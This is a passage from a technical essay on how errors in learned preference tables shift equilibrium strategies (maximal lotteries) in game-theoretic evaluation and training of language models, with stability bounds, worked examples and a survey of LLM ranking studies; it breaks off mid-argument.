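Their own example adds a cycle to a ranking. In the cyclic part C, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 1. In the transitive part T, the options have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and each payoff is the difference between two ratings. The combined matrix C + tT has these payoffs:

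- a against b: α = 1 + t
- b against c: β = 1 + t
- c against a: γ = 1 − 2t

While γ is positive, the cycle formula applies. The three payoffs add up to 3, and so the weights are

(β, γ, α) / 3 = ((1 + t)/3, (1 − 2t)/3, (1 + t)/3),

which agrees with the published formula. At t = 0 the strategy is uniform. As t rises to 1/2, the weights approach (1/2, 0, 1/2). Beyond 1/2, option a beats both rivals and the strategy is (1, 0, 0).

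At t = 1/2, a and c tie, a beats b by 1.5, and b beats c by 1.5. A mixture of a and c does not lose to b as long as at least half its weight is on a, so every strategy from (1/2, 0, 1/2) to (1, 0, 0) is an equilibrium. The highest-entropy rule picks (1/2, 0, 1/2), and the strategy jumps as soon as t exceeds 1/2.

The score of b jumps at the same point. Up to t = 1/2, its score is 0 because its loss to a and its win over c cancel out. Just past t = 1/2, the strategy is "always a" and b's score is −1.5, the log-odds of an 18% win rate. The scores of a and c don't jump there.

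*Re-evaluating Evaluation* also contains a cycle from real matches between Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat another program, Zen, 100% of the time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. The leads over 50% are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, so the equilibrium strategy picks the value version with probability 0.625, the policy version with 0.125 and Zen with 0.25. If the value version's true win rate against Zen were just over 50% instead of 40%, the equilibrium strategy would always pick the value version, a distance of 0.375 from the original strategy.

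Two rating systems were fitted to a larger set of matches that included these. Ordinary Elo cannot represent a cycle, and it predicted that the policy version would be the favourite against both rivals. A strategy computed from those predictions would always pick the policy version, which lost 70% of its matches against the value version. An extension of Elo with extra terms for cycles predicted the right favourite in all three contests, with errors of at most about 0.06. The strategy computed from its predictions has weights of about 0.64, 0.06 and 0.30, close to the weights from the match results.

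### What happens to the whole set of equilibria

The pattern in the jumps is easier to see in the set of all equilibria of a table than in one chosen equilibrium. This set is upper hemicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of tables approaches P, and equilibria of those tables approach some strategy, then that strategy is an equilibrium of P. In a preference game, each equilibrium in the sequence wins at least half the time against every option on its own table. Win rates vary continuously with both the table and the strategy, so the limiting strategy also wins at least half the time against every option on P.

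Tijs and Vrieze prove a general version of this result for zero-sum games. They deduce that if P has only one equilibrium, the equilibria of tables approaching P must approach that equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy can therefore jump only at tables with more than one equilibrium.

Such tables are rare. Brandl and colleagues show that the voter profiles with a unique maximal lottery form an open and dense set, which means that a small enough change to such a profile preserves uniqueness and an arbitrarily small change to any other profile can produce it. But an estimate can still end up on the wrong side of a tie without being a tie itself. With two options, the tie at 50% separates the tables where a wins from those where b wins. Tijs and Vrieze remark that, for every size of matrix above one by one, the games with a unique solution also form a disconnected set, so some of these games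 can't be joined by a continuous path without passing through a game with several solutions. When the true table is close to such a boundary, a small estimation error or a small shift in who is asked can put P̂ on the other side. How small the error must be to avoid this depends on the leads.

Lower hemicontinuity requires the opposite, that for every sequence of tables approaching P, each equilibrium of P is the limit of equilibria of those tables. The set of equilibria does not have this property. At ℓ = 0, picking a and b with equal probability is an equilibrium, but at ℓ = 0.000001 the only equilibrium is "always a". In the matrix C + tT at t = 1/2, the strategy (3/4, 0, 1/4) is an equilibrium, but when t is slightly smaller or larger, no equilibrium is close to it.

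The equilibrium strategy can jump even when only one player has a real choice. *Uniform Continuity of the Value of Zero-Sum Games with Differential Information* (Einy, Haimanko and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which a player picks a number s between 0 and 1 and receives s times a random number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If she learns nothing about the random number, her expected payoff is zero whatever she picks, so every s is optimal. Now suppose she learns only whether the random number is within 1/k of −1. In the likely case that it isn't, its average is slightly positive, at 1/(2k), so s = 1 is the only optimal choice. As k grows, the information becomes negligible, but the optimal choice in the likely case remains 1, so s = 0, which is optimal without any information, is not a limit of optimal choices.

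The equilibria that vanish remain nearly optimal. At ℓ = 0.000001, the equal mixture of a and b has a worst-case win rate only 0.0000005 below 1/2. *Continuity of the value and optimal strategies when common priors change* (Einy, Haimanko and Tumendemberel, 2009) therefore uses a weaker condition, approximate lower semicontinuity, which requires only that nearby games have *nearly* optimal strategies close to each optimal strategy of the original game. The paper proves this condition for zero-sum games in which the players' beliefs about an uncertain state change slightly.

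In preference games, sets of approximate equilibria vary continuously, and a short argument shows how fast. Choose a tolerance δ and consider all strategies with a worst-case win rate of at least 1/2 − δ. Let y be such a strategy for P, let x be an exact equilibrium of P, and let the uniform error ε be at most δ. Define

z = (1 − ε/δ) y + (ε/δ) x.

On P, the worst-case win rate of z is at least

(1 − ε/δ)(1/2 − δ) + (ε/δ)(1/2) = 1/2 − δ + ε.

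On P̂ it is lower by at most ε, so z is in the corresponding set for P̂. The total variation distance between y and z is at most ε/δ. With a tolerance of δ = 0.02 and an error of ε = 0.002, every approximate equilibrium of one table is within total variation distance 0.1 of an approximate equilibrium of the other.

The argument depends on being able to mix y with x. In an example from Tijs and Vrieze, a player chooses a number between −1 and 1, and even sets of approximately optimal strategies can lose members abruptly. All the negative numbers give the same payoff, which in the original game is below the best payoff by exactly the tolerance, so a tiny improvement in the best payoff rules them all out. Choosing a number between the negative ones and the best number doesn't help, because numbers just above the negative ones are hardly any better. In a preference game, by contrast, moving a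 little weight from y to x always recovers a proportionate part of the shortfall.

These sets give a continuous rule if we choose the strategy with the highest entropy among all those with a worst-case win rate of at least 1/2 − δ. With two options and a positive lead ℓ, this rule picks a with probability 1/2 or 1 − δ/ℓ, whichever is larger. If δ = 0.005, it picks each option half the time up to a lead of 0.01, and picks a 90% of the time at a lead of 0.05. The same tie-break does not make the exact equilibrium continuous, but it works here because the set it chooses from no longer expands and collapses at a tie. The chosen strategy's worst-case win rate can be δ below the best possible. Balduzzi and colleagues mention another smoothing method, perturbed best response, which also gives more stable strategies but is no longer invariant to redundant copies.

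### Near-duplicate options

The two-option switch can also happen in a larger matrix if two options have nearly the same win rates against all the others. In the cycle with leads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the equilibrium weights on a, b and c are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Suppose b is replaced with two copies, b₁ and b₂, that have the same win rates against a and c. If the copies tie with each other, any division of the weight of 1/2 between them is an equilibrium. If b₁ has any lead over b₂, b₁ gets the whole 1/2. So if b₁'s true win rate against b₂ is 49.9% but is estimated as 50.1%, half of the total probability moves from b₂ to b₁. The true worst-case win rate of the resulting strategy is 49.95%.

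Composition-consistency requires these jumps, because copies must divide their combined weight as they would if they were the only options. A 50.1% majority for one copy has the same effect on the division as a two-thirds majority.

One copy of b can get all of b's weight even when the copies aren't exact. A unique equilibrium always gives positive weight to an odd number of options. This is because the leads between those options form an antisymmetric matrix, in which swapping two options changes the sign of the entry. The rank of such a matrix is always even, and the weights are unique only if the rank is exactly one less than the number of options. A strategy that used a, c and both near-copies of b would use four options, so it could not be a unique equilibrium. If the near-copies are close enough to b, upper hemicontinuity keeps the weights on a and c near 1/3 and 1/6. Unless there is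 an exact tie, the rest of the weight must therefore go to just one near-copy.

Three copies of b can share its weight if they form a cycle of their own. If each beats the next by 0.0002, they divide the weight equally. The cycle formula depends only on the ratios of the leads, so errors of 0.0001 can change the division to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Estimating the leads accurately enough to determine the division would take an enormous number of comparisons. The division has almost no effect on the strategy's win rates, because if two options differ by at most η in their win rates against every option, moving a weight of w from one to the other changes each of the strategy's win rates by at most wη.

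Ties and near-ties of this kind are probably common, because a language model can write many answers that differ by only a word or two. Total variation distance is misleading in these cases, since replacing an answer with a paraphrase counts as much as replacing it with its opposite. But two answers with nearly the same win rates can also recommend opposite courses of action.

Balduzzi and colleagues use the highest-entropy tie-break partly to deal with copies. They prove that splitting an option's equilibrium weight among its exact copies in any proportion gives an equilibrium, and that adding up the copies' weights gives an equilibrium of the original table. If the original equilibrium is unique, the tie-break splits the weight equally and leaves the other weights unchanged. But the tie-break no longer applies once one copy has even a slight lead over another.

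The claim of invariance also fails for some tables that have several equilibria before any copy is added. Suppose that a and b tie, and that both beat c, a by 0.1 and b by 0.2. The equilibria are all the mixtures of a and b, and the one with the highest entropy gives each a weight of 1/2. If we add an exact copy of b, the highest-entropy equilibrium gives 1/3 each to a, b and the copy, so a's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The published proof shows that there is still an equilibrium with a at 1/2, but not that this equilibrium has the highest entropy.

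*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same weakness of entropy in a three-player game, in which one player chooses a prompt and the other two choose language models to answer it. The paper replaces ordinary entropy with "affinity entropy", which accounts for how similar the options' payoffs are. Maximizing affinity entropy gives each set of exact copies the same total weight, however many copies the set contains.

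Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts by adding redundant prompts chosen to make Gemini 1.5 Pro look bad. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first in their equilibrium ratings even with 500 such prompts, while its Elo rank dropped sharply with 250. Ordinary entropy did not give the same protection. The guarantee no longer holds for near-copies, although they report that the rankings "degrade gracefully". Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, which makes its first place less informative but doesn't much affect the comparison between rating methods. The experiment measured the models' ratings, which can be stable when the equilibrium weights are not. In a two-player preference game, affinity entropy would be another way to choose among exact equilibria, so the jump between two options would remain.

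Adding up the weights within each group of near-duplicates gives a steadier description of a strategy. If the preference matrix with one option per group has a unique equilibrium, the group totals approach that equilibrium's weights as the duplicates become exact. The totals can still jump when the contest between groups is close. Suppose 51% of voters prefer a to b, so the equilibrium strategy is "always a". Then a new option a′ is added, which 98% of voters rank right next to a. The other 2% rank a first, b second and a′ third. If 51% of all voters prefer a′ to a, then a beats b, b beats a′ and a′ beats a, each with a lead of 0.01, and b's weight jumps from 0 to 1/3.

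*Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) finds similar failures in voting rules that are immune to perfect clones, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. With four or more candidates, none of the rules it studies is immune to approximate clones in general. In data from Scottish local elections, small deliberative juries and figure skating competitions, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the outcome.

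## When the strategy stays put, and how fast it moves

The largest error that leaves the equilibrium strategy unchanged depends on the leads in the table. The simplest case is a table with a Condorcet winner. If the winner's smallest lead is m and P̂ meets the constant-sum condition, the winner's learned leads are all at least m − ε. As long as ε is below m, the same option is the Condorcet winner in both tables, and x̂ = x exactly. For example, if an option leads its three rivals by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.15, it remains the only option the strategy plays under any error below 0.04.

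Without the constant-sum condition, the safe error in this example is only 0.02. The option's learned win rate may be ε too high against itself and ε too low against its closest rival, so the gap of m between the two rates can close once ε reaches m/2.

### The stability radius

The stability radius of a table's equilibrium strategy is the largest uniform error below which the strategy is certain not to change. The stability radius of its support, the set of options the strategy uses, is defined in the same way. If the table has a Condorcet winner, both radii equal m.

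In a three-option cycle, if ε is below the smallest of the three leads, every learned lead keeps its sign, so the options still form a cycle and x̂ uses all three. The support radius is therefore the smallest lead, which is 0.1 for the cycle with leads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The weights have no such radius, because even a tiny error changes the weights if it alters the ratios of the leads.

The cycle formula also gives the largest possible change. Option b's weight is γ/(α + β + γ), which is highest when γ is overestimated by ε and the other two leads are underestimated by ε. With ε = 0.05, the learned leads are then 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35, and b's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.636. With three options, the total variation distance equals the largest change in any one weight, so here it is 0.136. In general, the largest distance is

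ε(1 + w)/(S − ε),

where w is the largest true weight and S is the sum of the true leads.

The true leads are unknown, but the radius of the learned table gives an equally valid test, because P is within ε of P̂. If an option's smallest learned lead is 0.06 and ε is known to be below 0.06, that option is the true Condorcet winner.

### How fast the weights move

For a larger support, the weights solve a system of linear equations. Let A be the table of true leads between the k options that x uses. The strategy x ties with each of them, because a positive average lead against any of them would give x a positive average lead against itself. So Ax = 0, and the weights sum to 1. If x̂ has the same support, it solves Âx̂ = 0, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

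A(x̂ − x) = −(Â − A)x̂.

For very small errors this is the derivative of the system, Ax′ = −A′x. Each entry on the right-hand side is an average of errors, so none is larger than ε. How far x̂ can be from x then depends on σ, the smallest nonzero singular value of A. When the equilibrium is unique, σ is the smallest factor by which A changes the length of any vector perpendicular to x. The part of x̂ − x that is perpendicular to x therefore has a length of at most √k·ε/σ. The remaining part follows from the requirement that the weights sum to 1, and converting lengths to total variation distance gives

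distance between x and x̂ ≤ kε/σ.

In a three-option cycle, σ is √(α² + β² + γ²), so the strategy's movement scales as ε divided by the overall size of the leads. Because σ is at least as large as the largest lead, while the support radius depends on the smallest, a strategy can move very slowly as the error grows and still be close to a jump. With leads of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.3, an error of 0.005 moves the strategy by at most 0.012, but an error slightly above 0.01 can reverse the smallest lead, which moves about half of the total weight to one option.

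With five options, σ can be tiny even when every lead is large. For example, if the options are arranged in a circle and each beats the next by 0.16 and the one after that by 0.10, the equilibrium is uniform and unique, but σ is only 0.002. If the ratio of the two leads were the golden ratio, about 1.618, instead of 1.6, σ would be zero and the table would have many equilibria. The closest contest in the table is 60 to 40, but an error of 0.0006 can push one of the five options out of the support.

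### Options that the strategy leaves out

The linear system covers only the options in the support. The others must also keep losing to the strategy, and a small average lead over one of them can be easy to overturn. Suppose that a, b and c form a cycle with leads of 0.1, so that x is uniform. A fourth option, d, beats a by 0.3 but loses to b and c by 0.16 each. The average lead of x over d is

(0.16 + 0.16 − 0.30)/3 = 0.0067,

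and d gets no weight.

Every lead in this table is at least 0.1, but the support radius is only about 0.0022. The most harmful errors overestimate d in each of its contests and shift some of the strategy's weight to a, the option that d beats. When the errors are just larger than this radius, x̂ drops c and puts weights of about 0.28 on a, 0.54 on b and 0.18 on d. Its total variation distance from x is then 0.38, although its true worst-case win rate is still 49.8%.

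A general test combines the two requirements. Let w now be the smallest weight in the support, and s the smallest average lead of x over any excluded option. The support is certain to stay the same if

kε/σ < w and ε + kε/σ < s.

The first inequality keeps every weight positive. In the second, kε/σ accounts for the change in the strategy, and ε accounts for the error in the contests with the excluded option. The test is conservative. In the cycle with leads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it guarantees stability only for errors up to 0.021, although the true radius is 0.1.

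*Convergence of log(1/ϵ) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2024) found that the same three features govern how quickly some common algorithms solve a zero-sum game: the smallest weight, the slack of the excluded options, and how far the linear system is from having several solutions. It also proves that if a game's support survives all perturbations up to some size δ, none of the three can be very small, so tables with a large radius are also easier to solve.

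### Why a unique equilibrium is not enough

If the leads are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the table has a unique equilibrium with probability one. The equilibrium is also guaranteed to be unique in an election where an odd number of voters each give a strict ranking, because the votes for i over j minus the votes for j over i is then odd for every pair. Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997), in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, proved that such a game has a unique equilibrium if all its payoffs off the diagonal are odd integers. For the result about voters, Brandl and Brandt cite both this paper and Le Breton (2005), *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*.

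A short parity argument explains the result. Take all the options that at least one equilibrium uses. Every equilibrium ties with each of them, so its weights solve the linear system for that set of options. Whether an integer matrix has an odd determinant depends only on which entries are odd. For an even number of options, with zeros on the diagonal and odd numbers elsewhere, the determinant is odd and so isn't zero. The system for any even number of these options therefore has only the zero solution, which means the solutions for the full set form at most a line through zero. At most one point on that line has weights that sum to 1, so there is only one equilibrium.

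Uniqueness rules out exact ties but not near-ties. With 1,001 voters, the guarantee still holds for a vote of 501 to 500, a lead of 0.0005 that one voter can reverse by changing her mind. When ε is larger than the radius, P and P̂ may each have a unique equilibrium, and the two equilibria may share no options.

### A bound that covers every error

One bound on the distance between strategies holds whatever the size of ε, and whether or not the equilibrium is unique. The equilibria of P are the distributions with an average lead of at least zero against every option, which makes them the solutions of a system of linear inequalities. In 1952 Alan Hoffman proved that the distance from any point to the solutions of such a system is at most a constant times the largest amount by which the point violates an inequality. The constant depends on the coefficients of the system, which here are the true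 leads. Since x̂ loses by at most ε to any option, it violates no inequality by more than ε, and so

distance from x̂ to the nearest equilibrium of P ≤ H(P)·ε.

For a fixed P, as the estimate improves, the distance from the computed strategy to the set of true equilibria therefore shrinks at least in proportion to the error. But H(P) has no upper limit across tables. With two options and a lead of ℓ, a strategy that puts weight q on the weaker option loses to the stronger one by qℓ and is at distance q from the equilibrium, so H = 1/ℓ, which is 1,000 for a lead of 0.001.

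For any Condorcet winner the constant is 1/m, and for a three-option cycle it is one over the smallest lead. For example, in the cycle with leads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, moving 0.05 of the weight from a to b makes the strategy lose by 0.005 to both a and b. The weight moved is 10 times the loss, and 10 is one over the smallest lead. For both a Condorcet winner and a three-option cycle, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, exactly when ε reaches the radius, so it gives no information beyond that point. In the circle of five, the constant is more than 800.

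The inequality also holds with the tables swapped. Under P̂, the true strategy x loses by at most ε to any option, so it lies within H(P̂)·ε of an equilibrium of P̂. H(P̂) is computable from the learned table.

Anagnostides and Sandholm use the same type of bound, in which the duality gap is at least κ times the distance to the equilibrium. They show that κ can be arbitrarily small with just three options per player. In their example, the first player receives a payoff only when both players pick the same option. The payoffs for the three options are g, 2g and 1, where g is close to zero. One pair of strategies has a duality gap of only g, but its distance from the only equilibrium is nearly 1 or more. They also prove that adding a little independent random noise to every payoff makes a very small κ unlikely. This theorem does not apply directly to preference tables, because the constant-sum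 condition ties each entry to its mirror entry, so noise in the two cannot be independent. The paper leaves dependent noise to future work.

### Classical results on perturbed games

Much of the older literature concerns completely mixed games, in which every optimal strategy uses every option. *Perturbation theory of completely mixed matrix games* (Cohen, 1986) covers games with a single payoff table, and *Perturbation theory of completely mixed bimatrix games* (1989) gives formulas for the first and second derivatives of the solution when each player has a separate table. These derivatives exist because small changes to the payoffs don't add options to the support or remove them from it. *On Completely Mixed Games* (Thiruvankatachari, Gomatam and Kumar, 2024) gives a test for games with a value of zero, such as a preference game expressed in leads. Such a game is completely mixed exactly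 when, for every option, a bonus of 1 for the first player when both players pick that option makes the value positive. Every such bonus does so in a three-option cycle, but if there is a Condorcet winner, a bonus on any other option leaves the value at zero because the second player can pick the Condorcet winner.

*A stability concept for matrix game optimal strategies* (Troutt, 1986) identifies a type of error that leaves a completely mixed strategy unchanged. Suppose a preference model overrates option i by a fixed amount u_i whenever i comes first, whatever the second option is. This adds the same amount to every entry in row i. A strategy that had equal win rates against all options still does, so it stays optimal for the first player as long as the errors are small enough that the second player's strategy still uses every option. Averaging the two orders, which improves the win-rate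 guarantee, would change the strategy here because it turns the error for each pair into (u_i − u_j)/2.

Mills showed in 1956 that the value of a table M₀ + εM₁ initially changes at a rate of pᵀM₁q as ε increases from zero, when p and q are the only optimal strategies for M₀. In a preference game under the constant-sum condition, p and q both equal x, and the rate is zero because the error in entry (i, j) cancels the error in entry (j, i).

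Chatterjee, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024), in *Value-Positivity for Matrix Games*, ask whether one fixed strategy can guarantee the original value for all sufficiently small ε. Their main example shows that it may be impossible even when the value goes up:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 + ε | −1 − 3ε |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 + 2ε |

At ε = 0 the value is zero, and the row player's only optimal strategy is to pick each row half the time. For positive ε the value rises to ε²/(2 + 3ε), but the half-and-half strategy loses ε/2 against the right column. Giving more weight to the top row increases this loss, and giving it less lets the column player win by choosing the left column. With ε = 0.1, a player who knows ε can guarantee 0.004, while one who keeps the old strategy can lose 0.05.

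In a preference game with the constant-sum condition, the value is always 1/2, so the remaining question is whether a fixed strategy still guarantees a win rate of at least 1/2. A Condorcet winner keeps this guarantee for errors up to the radius, but a mixed strategy generally loses it under arbitrarily small errors. The changes in its win rates against the options it uses, weighted by its probabilities x, average to zero, so if one of these win rates rises, another falls below 1/2. Chatterjee and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a fixed strategy is safe, but it requires the direction of the perturbation as input, and that direction is unknown for errors in a learned table.

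### Leads and cycles in language-model data

In published comparisons of language models, the error is often larger than the radius, mainly because the best models are closely matched. Cycles seem to be a smaller problem. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) computed a preference matrix for selected models from the public conversations of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to their own prompts. GPT-4 beat every other selected model, although the full table did not fit a consistent ranking. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, used more recent votes from the same site, now called LMArena, and found that the maximal lottery put its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. By contrast, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2018), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, report that comparisons of search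 engines' ranking algorithms regularly lack a Condorcet winner.

A Condorcet winner's lead over its closest rival may be very small. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two well-chosen votes from an arena dataset of 57,477 preferences was enough to change the top-ranked model. The ranking came from a Bradley–Terry model, which fits one strength score to each language model. Changing the leader took 38 votes when the second-placed model was excluded, and 63 when the second to fifth were excluded. These numbers suggest that the top contests were nearly even, but they are not stability radii, because a fitted score combines results against many opponents, while a maximal lottery uses each contest separately.

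The errors are much larger than that. If the same 57,477 votes covered only ten models, each of the 45 pairs would have about 1,277 comparisons, and Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee with 95% confidence that no entry is off by more than 0.054. The leader would then need at least 55.4% of the vote against its closest rival to be certain of keeping its place. With fifty models, each pair would have about 47 comparisons and the bound would rise to 0.34, which is too large to guarantee the place of almost any leader. The actual errors are probably smaller than these bounds, but not small enough to determine the winner of a contest at 50.5%.

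Khalaf and colleagues provide a rough check with real data. They computed lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the other 20%. The win rates of the ordinary maximal lottery differed by roughly 6 percentage points between the two sets. A win rate can differ that much only if at least one entry of the table does too. The smaller test set is noisier, so the figure probably overstates the error in the table that produced the lottery.

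Changing who votes can matter more than collecting more votes. When Khalaf and colleagues grouped the LMArena votes by the language of the prompt, the five most disputed pairs of models had reversal rates of 42% to 47%. The reversal rate is the probability that two groups, drawn in proportion to their size, prefer different models. These pairs were selected for being the most disputed, so they are not typical. Still, collecting more votes with the same mix of languages would not show what the leads would be under a different mix.

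The evidence on individual answers, which matters more for training, mostly concerns AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested whether language models judge long answers to the same question consistently. When the models compared three answers in pairs, GPT-4o's verdicts formed a cycle 4.7% of the time, Llama-4's 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's 15.3%. A judge that flipped coins would produce a cycle at least a quarter of the time.

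Single verdicts can form a cycle even when the underlying probabilities do not. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) analyses a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, in which the true preference matrix has no cycles. One random verdict per pair still produces some, almost all of them among options with neighbouring ranks. The expected number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of options, while the number of possible triples grows with the cube of the number of options. *ELSPR* (2025) likewise suggests that AI judges tend to be inconsistent when the difference in quality is too small for them to notice. These cycles have small leads, so the support radius is small too. But *ELSPR* also describes judges that weigh several qualities against each other, and if each answer in a cycle is better than the next on two of three qualities, the leads can be large.

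*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people rank three responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle stays above a fixed positive number however many people take part. Real preferences seem to be more orderly. *TASTE* (2026) collected designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics on nine criteria, with 80 tests for each. Random rankings would produce majority cycles in 21.1% of tests. The observed rates were at or below this level on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. The samples are small and cover graphics rather than text, but the results show no sign of large opposing groups that would make cycles common.

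Cycles are easier to find when the comparisons combine several measures of performance. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats metrics such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters and reports widespread cycles among language models on standard exam questions. For each cycle it records a "buffer", the smallest score gap behind any of the three wins, which is like a support radius measured in the units of the metrics. Because the search tried many combinations of metrics and kept the most robust cycle, the results show that cycles exist but not how common they are.

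None of these studies measures the largest error of a preference model over all the answers a language model could write. If an answer beats each of its rivals at least 60% of the time, the error would have to stay below 0.1 in every contest involving that answer to guarantee that the equilibrium strategy doesn't change. That is plausible for a short list of clearly different answers, but not for the full set of possible answers, where the best answer's lead over its own paraphrases is close to zero and so the radius is too.

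## What the win-rate guarantee says about the chosen policy

When the error in the learned table is larger than the stability radius, the computed strategy x̂ may share no options with the true equilibrium x. Under the constant-sum condition, x̂ still wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons against every option. But many strategies can meet this bound, and their win rates against a particular opponent can differ widely.

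### How many strategies meet the floor

A strategy is near-optimal here if its true worst-case win rate is at least 1/2 − ε. Every true equilibrium is near-optimal, and so is x̂. Any mixture of near-optimal strategies is also near-optimal, because its win rate against each option is a weighted average of their win rates. For example, if each of fifty paraphrases of an answer has a true win rate of at least 1/2 − ε against every option, every distribution over the fifty is near-optimal.

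With two options and a lead of ℓ, a near-optimal strategy can put a weight of up to ε/ℓ on the weaker option. For ε = 0.02, that is 20% if the lead is 0.1, and 100% if the lead is 0.02 or less. In a table of any size, every strategy is near-optimal exactly when no lead is larger than ε. If one option beats another by more than ε, always picking the loser violates the guarantee, and if none does, no average of leads can be below −ε. So when every contest is between 48% and 52% and the error is 0.02, every strategy meets the guarantee, even one chosen without any data.

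In the three-option cycle with leads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the equilibrium weights on a, b and c are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. For ε = 0.02, the near-optimal strategies form a triangle around this point, with corners at about (0.13, 0.70, 0.17), (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) and (0.33, 0.40, 0.27). The triangle covers 4% of the area of all possible strategies, and its farthest corner is at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the equilibrium. Always picking b becomes near-optimal at ε = 0.1 and always picking c at ε = 0.2. By ε = 0.3, every strategy is near-optimal.

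P is unknown in practice, but P̂ gives a usable substitute for the set of equilibria. The strategies with a worst-case win rate of at least 1/2 − ε on P̂ include every true equilibrium, and each of them has a true win rate of at least 1/2 − 2ε against every option. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) proves a result of this kind for games in general and describes it as perfect recall with approximately perfect precision.

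Some near-optimal strategies can't result from solving a preference matrix with errors. If a beats b by 0.1 and the error is at most 0.02, picking b 20% of the time is near-optimal, but solving P̂ always gives "always a" because the error is too small to reverse the lead. Balcan and Braverman (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, identify the strategies that errors can produce in two-player games generally. If each payoff can be wrong by up to ε, these are the "well-supported" 2ε-equilibria, in which each player uses only options whose payoffs are within 2ε of the best available. A near-optimal strategy can occasionally use a worse option than that, so the near-optimal set exaggerates the possible damage when the leads are large.

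### Opponents that the guarantee does not protect

Suppose that a and b are nearly tied, and that a beats a third option, d, much more often than b does:

| Strategy | True win rate against a | Against b | Against d | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always a** | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| **always b** | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.499 |

The true equilibrium is "always a". If the learned table is correct except that it has b beating a 50.1% of the time instead of 49.9%, x̂ is "always b". This error of 0.002 lowers the worst-case win rate by 0.001 and the win rate against d by 0.39.

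These numbers can arise even if everyone's preferences are consistent. They match a population in which 11.1% of people rank the options a-b-d, 39% a-d-b, 39.9% b-a-d and 10% d-b-a. Switching from a to b raises the share of people who get their last choice from 10% to 39%.

The win rate against an option j can fall by at most x's lead over j plus ε. The equilibrium ties with every option it uses, so win rates against those options can fall by at most ε. Win rates against weak options can fall the most. With ε = 0.02, the guarantee allows a fall from 100% to 48%. An error can also raise a win rate. If b were the true equilibrium and the table wrongly favoured a, the win rate against d would rise from 51% to 90%.

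If x̂ is within a total variation distance D of x, no win rate can change by more than D, so a stable strategy also has stable win rates. The example also cannot occur under the Bradley–Terry model, because the odds in that model multiply along a chain. If a beats b 50.1% of the time and b beats d 51% of the time, a must beat d about 51.1% of the time, rather than 90%. But the equilibrium approach is meant for preferences that this model cannot describe. In the example that Lanctot and colleagues use to criticise Elo, an error just above 0.05 in A's win rate against B would change the equilibrium from A to B and lower the win rate against C from 90% to 52%.

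### Win rates against a fixed baseline

Developers often report a model's win rate against one fixed opponent, such as its starting version. This win rate can drop sharply after a small change in the preference data, even though the new policy is still nearly optimal. In the example, a team that used d as its baseline would see its win rate fall from 90% to 51% and might conclude that training had failed, although the new policy would still win 49.9% of the time against the old one.

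The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between models. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally measures each model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo. Different baselines produced different rankings. A round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, raised the Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement between two rankings) with human rankings from Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3%.

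*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) tests each of 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the correlation with a full round-robin ranking was 0.957 when Gemma 3 27B was the baseline and 0.818 when o3 was. The judge preferred o3 to every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts could not separate the others. The paper recommends a mediocre baseline when a fixed one is unavoidable. This is sensible advice for ranking models, but the equilibrium guarantee is weak against mediocre opponents, because a good policy has a large lead over them that the guarantee does not protect.

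Two of the policies that Pásztor and colleagues trained were almost tied against each other, with win rates of 49.7% and 50.3%, and their win rates against the starting model were also close, at 72.1% and 73.4%. However, the researchers had chosen the training settings for both policies by their win rates against the starting model, which made similar results more likely.

A team that cares about one baseline can include it in the choice of strategy. Pick a tolerance δ of at least ε, and among all strategies with a learned worst-case win rate of at least 1/2 − δ, choose the one with the highest learned win rate against d. In the example, δ = 0.02 brings back "always a". The earlier argument for mixing a near-optimal strategy with an equilibrium also limits the loss here. The true win rate against d is at most

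2ε + ε/(2δ)

below the best that any strategy with a true worst-case win rate of 1/2 − δ could achieve. For ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.02, this is 0.054. The cost is a weaker floor of 1/2 − δ − ε.

### The argument that the jump is harmless

One could argue that none of this matters:

1. All that matters about a policy is how much people prefer its answers.
2. The worst-case win rate measures how much people prefer them.
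3. Policies with equal worst-case win rates are therefore equally good.

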